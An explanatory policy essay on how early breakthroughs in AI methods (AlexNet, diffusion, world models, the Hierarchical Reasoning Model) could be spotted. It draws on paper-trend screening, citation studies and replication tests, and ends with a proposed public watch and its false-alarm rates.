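AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the default chance of a large jump "quite low". It finds the arguments that AGI will be an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. This view fits Christiano's expectations better than Byrnes's. But a capability can surprise people without a large jump. For example, AlexNet was three to six years ahead of a short trend, and diffusion overtook GANs by a tiny margin.

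### How much notice the three cases gave

The length of the warning depends on which sign a watcher would have taken seriously:

| Surprise | Earliest sign | First strong result | Last clear sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | LeCun's 1989 network: 23 years | Traffic-sign contest, 2011: 13 months | Cireşan's paper, February 2012: 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Work on related sequences in the 1990s: over 20 years | Xu's contact predictions, 2016: 4 years | DeepMind's first contest entry, 2018: 2 years |
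| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | The original diffusion paper, 2015: 7 years | Song and Ermon's model, 2019: about 3 years | DALL·E 2, April 2022: 4 months |

The earliest signs would have been of little use, since nobody could have justified preparing for AlexNet in 1989. The first strong results came one to four years before the shifts, which is a more realistic estimate of the time available to prepare. That is a short time for lawmaking. The EU, for example, has kept the same compute threshold for more than two years while governments and experts pressed for a change.

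Three cases are a small sample, and all three methods succeeded. A table of methods that had strong early results and then faded would look much the same except in the last column. Judging how useful an early sign is requires counting these failures too.

### Counting the false alarms

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, did this for 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Their rule flagged a topic that met four conditions:

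- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They applied the rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and counted a topic as having taken off if its yearly number of papers at least tripled by 2025.

| | Took off | Did not take off |
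|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The rule was correct for 27% of the topics it flagged, twice the 13.5% expected from random choice. It caught 19 of the 30 topics that took off. The false alarms included federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices. The number of papers on it rose 2.5-fold and then levelled off.

The test was easier than it looks. These conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of papers on a topic could triple while its share of the field grew by only about a third. Khanbayov and Kurban fixed their numerical limits on data up to 2021, but chose the conditions partly by studying LLMs, diffusion models and a graphics technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, all of which surged during the test period.

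A more serious problem for oversight is that papers can follow a capability. The conferences had almost no diffusion papers before 2021 and about 128 in 2022, the year Stable Diffusion became available for anyone to download. The count rose to 757 in 2023 and 2,101 in 2025. Someone who waited for this surge in papers would have learned about diffusion from the news first.

The rule also excludes old ideas that come back. It missed the surge in interpretability because papers on that topic had appeared before 2020. It would have missed neural networks in 2012 for the same reason.

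### Papers that wait for decades

Researchers who study citations call a paper that people ignore for years and then suddenly cite a "sleeping beauty". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched for such papers among 22 million. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and measured how far below the line it had stayed:

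B = sum over the years of (citations on the line − actual citations) ÷ actual citations

When the actual number is zero, they divide by one. Suppose a paper receives 0, 1, 1, 2 and 20 citations in five successive years. The line runs through 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, so B = 4 + 9 + 6.5 = 19.5. A paper whose citations rose along the line would score zero.

Ke and colleagues found a continuous range between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited. Many papers became influential more than 50 years after publication, and the most extreme cases were often recognized in a different discipline. Standard models of citation can't predict such late recognition, because they assume that a paper either attracts attention early or never does.

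But a public body could not keep every old paper under review. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding by van Raan that papers with almost no citations become much less likely ever to be noticed as the years pass. The best use of limited effort is probably to recheck ideas that are a few years old and ask specialists in neighbouring fields about them. This would have helped more with diffusion, which came from physics and was taken up after five years, than with backpropagation, which took decades.

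### Is AI research getting narrower?

If nearly everyone works on the same methods, fewer people are left to develop an alternative or recognise one. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into several hundred topics and measured how evenly the work was spread. One of their measures sums the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher figure means narrower research. For example, four equal topics give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one topic with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52.

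On most of the measures used by Klinger and colleagues, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Research involving companies was narrower than the rest and concentrated on deep learning. Some of the most prestigious universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the narrowest institutions, though estimates for single institutions are very uncertain. Klinger and colleagues explain that research can narrow even when everyone would benefit from variety, because a researcher who keeps working on an alternative bears the burden, while the whole field benefits if the dominant method runs into trouble.

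Newer studies suggest the narrowing has continued. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of random pairs of papers. Computer-science papers became steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, while physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. The trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that inequality between AI topics fell until about 2012, then rose.

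That last result conflicts with Klinger and colleagues' finding that diversity grew between 2012 and 2017. The two studies used different papers and divided them into different topics, so the timing is uncertain. Similar vocabulary also doesn't always mean similar ideas. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer-science papers had become more uniform in structure, and that much of an apparent narrowing in biomedical research came from standard phrases about licences and authors' roles.

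A topic's share of papers can shrink even as more people work on it. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied published eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017, so a topic whose share had halved would still have four times as many papers. More people than ever may therefore be working on neglected methods, but anyone looking for their work has more papers to search through.

### Rival approaches in late 2026

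The best-funded alternative to LLMs is the world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action, so that a robot can test a plan before moving. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers LLMs a dead end. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion, but describes research from LeCun's circle showing that current world models are still brittle.

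LeCun's method, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), predicts a compressed description of a future image instead of every pixel, which lets it ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. One of the clearest measured results comes from JEPA Dots, a robot controller with only 39 million parameters that the Chinese company 智澄AI and researchers from Tsinghua and Stanford released in December 2026. 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) explains that in earlier designs, the wording of an instruction could change the predicted result of an action. If a robot picks up a red cup, the result should be the same whether its instructions mentioned the red cup or the blue one, so JEPA Dots keeps language out of the part that makes predictions.

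JEPA Dots completed 84.9% of attempts at 40 tasks from LIBERO, a test of robot manipulation. SmolVLA-240M, a model about six times as large, had scored 82.8%. The result is evidence that the method is efficient. But the team had trained JEPA Dots on these tasks and compared it with other small models, so the result doesn't show that the method beats the best robot controllers or can handle unfamiliar tasks.

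World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, has taken a route closer to the dominant approach. According to *Atlas* (World Labs, 2026), the company's Atlas model can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs better than specialised systems can, and can generate a minute of video along a camera path the user chooses. Atlas combines a transformer with diffusion, and the company reports that it improves with more training compute. In September, World Labs agreed to join the chip maker AMD, in a deal it expects to close by the end of the year (World Labs, 2026). People who trust compute-based oversight expect this pattern, in which a new approach needs scale and moves to a large company to get it.

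Other rivals change how a model processes or produces text. State space models such as Mamba keep only a summary of earlier text, so their computation grows in proportion to the text's length. A transformer's attention compares every pair of words, so doubling the length quadruples the computation for attention. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 3 conference papers on state space models in 2023 and 42 in 2025. Google DeepMind, one of the leading companies, announced an experimental text diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025. The same year, Sakana AI published a design called the Continuous Thought Machine. The Tokyo company was co-founded by Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer at Google.

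All of these systems are neural networks trained by backpropagation, so they are more familiar to today's researchers than the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. They are also easy to find. A low-cost result from a little-known laboratory, like one in 2025, is harder to spot.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a small laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They reported that it solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning that had long been difficult for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM had 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and was trained on only about 1,000 puzzles. Posts about it received more than four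 million views.

Sapient attributed the result to a design inspired by the brain. One part of the network plans slowly while another works quickly on details, and the two alternate until they reach an answer. HRM then passes that answer through the network again and decides whether to revise it or stop. It also trains on altered copies of each puzzle, for example with the grid rotated or the colours swapped, and chooses the most common of its answers to the copies.

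ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, checked the claim on puzzles it had kept private. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of 100 such puzzles. The drop from 41% was at the high end of normal variation, but a model that had only adapted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved only 2%. The two runs cost about $350 in total.

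The team then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the score on the public puzzles:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the slow and fast parts with a plain transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 percentage points |
| Allow one revision of the answer instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the 400 puzzles in the test | Falls from 41% to 31% |
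| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Hardly changes |

The brain-inspired design contributed little. The five-point gap may even overstate its value, because HRM used more computation than the transformer, which nobody had tuned for the task. Repeated revision mattered far more, mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on a single pass than one trained without revision. An older design, the Universal Transformer, had already used a similar loop.

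The fourth row shows how narrow the ability was. HRM trains on the example grids of the puzzles it will be tested on, though not on the answers, and gives each puzzle an identifying label. It can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't seen in training, whereas an LLM can try a new puzzle without training on it first. HRM's score is therefore poor evidence of a general ability to reason.

A separate attempt to reproduce the work, *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, also found its performance fragile, especially on ARC-AGI-2. But the idea of a very small network that revises its own answers survived the criticism, and ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's "Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks".

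The tests showed, at little expense, that the headline made HRM look more impressive than it was, but also that a watcher would have missed a real effect by dismissing the model because of its size. But the tests depended on Sapient having published its code, and ARC Prize reported no results for other sizes of the model. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a component that adds five points in a tiny model might add more in a large one, or it might add nothing.

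### What a watcher can see

Money is the easiest sign to follow, since anyone can notice a $1.03 billion start-up or a sale to AMD without a special programme. But funding shows what investors believe, and it would not have revealed the Toronto team or the first diffusion paper. Open benchmarks are better for judging an unfamiliar method, because anyone can compare its score with others. Papers and code are better still, because they let other people find out why the method works.

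Companies can withhold all of this except the funding. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that AMI Labs and World Labs disclose little about their commercial plans, apparently to avoid attracting competitors. Secrecy about methods matters more for oversight than secrecy about products, and the leading LLM companies have withheld details of their methods since at least GPT-4. If one of them found a much better way to train a model, outsiders might learn of it only when a product improved.

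AI systems that do research could also shorten the warning time. Diffusion took five years to develop largely because few people were interested in it. A company could have its models retry thousands of neglected ideas, keep the failures private and scale up the one that worked. The fifteen weeks between Anthropic's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and the full proof may be a better guide to the pace of such research than the years in the table of historical cases. Public bodies could use the same tools to reproduce published results much faster than people can, but they would need access to check results that companies keep private.

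Scores also go out of date if a system keeps learning after release. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method, developed with LeCun, that lets a robot's world model adjust during planning, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

### A workable watch

A public body could combine three activities, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others.

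An oversight body could fund open contests that measure results on hidden problems, as the protein-structure contest CASP and ARC Prize do. Such contests can test any method, and they could use harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones, such as finding flaws in software written for the contest. But a developer can choose not to enter, as DeepMind could have done in 2020.

It could also reproduce surprising results from small models, starting with those that score far better than their compute would suggest. The staff would test the system on hidden problems, remove one component at a time, and train it at three or four sizes to see whether its advantage grows. This would have been useful in 2019, when Song and Ermon's model came close to matching GANs. Reproducing a result depends on the inventors publishing enough detail.

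For unpublished methods, governments could require developers to report large gains in efficiency:

efficiency gain = compute the reference method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

If a standard transformer needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 10^21, the gain is tenfold. A duty to report gains of tenfold or more would produce few reports, since most of the individual improvements Gundlach and colleagues measured reduced compute by less than a factor of two. It would have covered the transformer, which needed about a sixtieth of the compute of an earlier translation system. Regulators would have to fix the reference method and the test in advance, because otherwise a developer could choose a comparison that made the gain look small.

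A reporting duty has drawbacks. Applying it only to large companies would miss small laboratories, but applying it to everyone would make thousands of researchers run comparisons they don't need. The reports would also have to stay confidential, because a list of the most efficient training methods would be valuable to thieves. And the formula fails when the older method can't reach the score at any affordable price, as with AlphaFold 2, so contests are a better way to catch such cases.

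### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose the public body follows 1,000 research topics, ten of which will lead to a shift that matters for safety. Its staff screen papers about as accurately as Khanbayov and Kurban's rule, which caught 63% of the topics that took off and wrongly flagged 27% of the rest. They then try to reproduce the main result behind each flagged topic. Nobody has measured how well that would work, so assume it confirms 90% of the flagged topics that will lead to a shift and 5% of those that won't.

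| Stage | Real shifts | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After screening papers | 6 | 267 | 2% |
| After reproducing results | 6 | 13 | 30% |

Screening alone is nearly useless here because only 1% of these topics will lead to an important shift. The same rule was right 27% of the time in the original test, where 13.5% of the topics took off. If only one of the 1,000 topics led to an important shift, about 4% of the final alarms would be right.

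ARC Prize accepts only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. At that price, 273 attempts would cost at most about $2.7 million in computing, plus staff and any training of larger models. Thirteen false alarms would do little harm if each led only to an offer of free safety testing, but they would be much harder to justify if each imposed the EU's systemic-risk duties on a small laboratory.

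The paper screen would also miss about four of the ten real shifts, and later checks would not recover them. A contest or a company's report might reveal some, but the 1,000 topics would not include the work of a laboratory that published nothing, entered no contest and had no duty to report.
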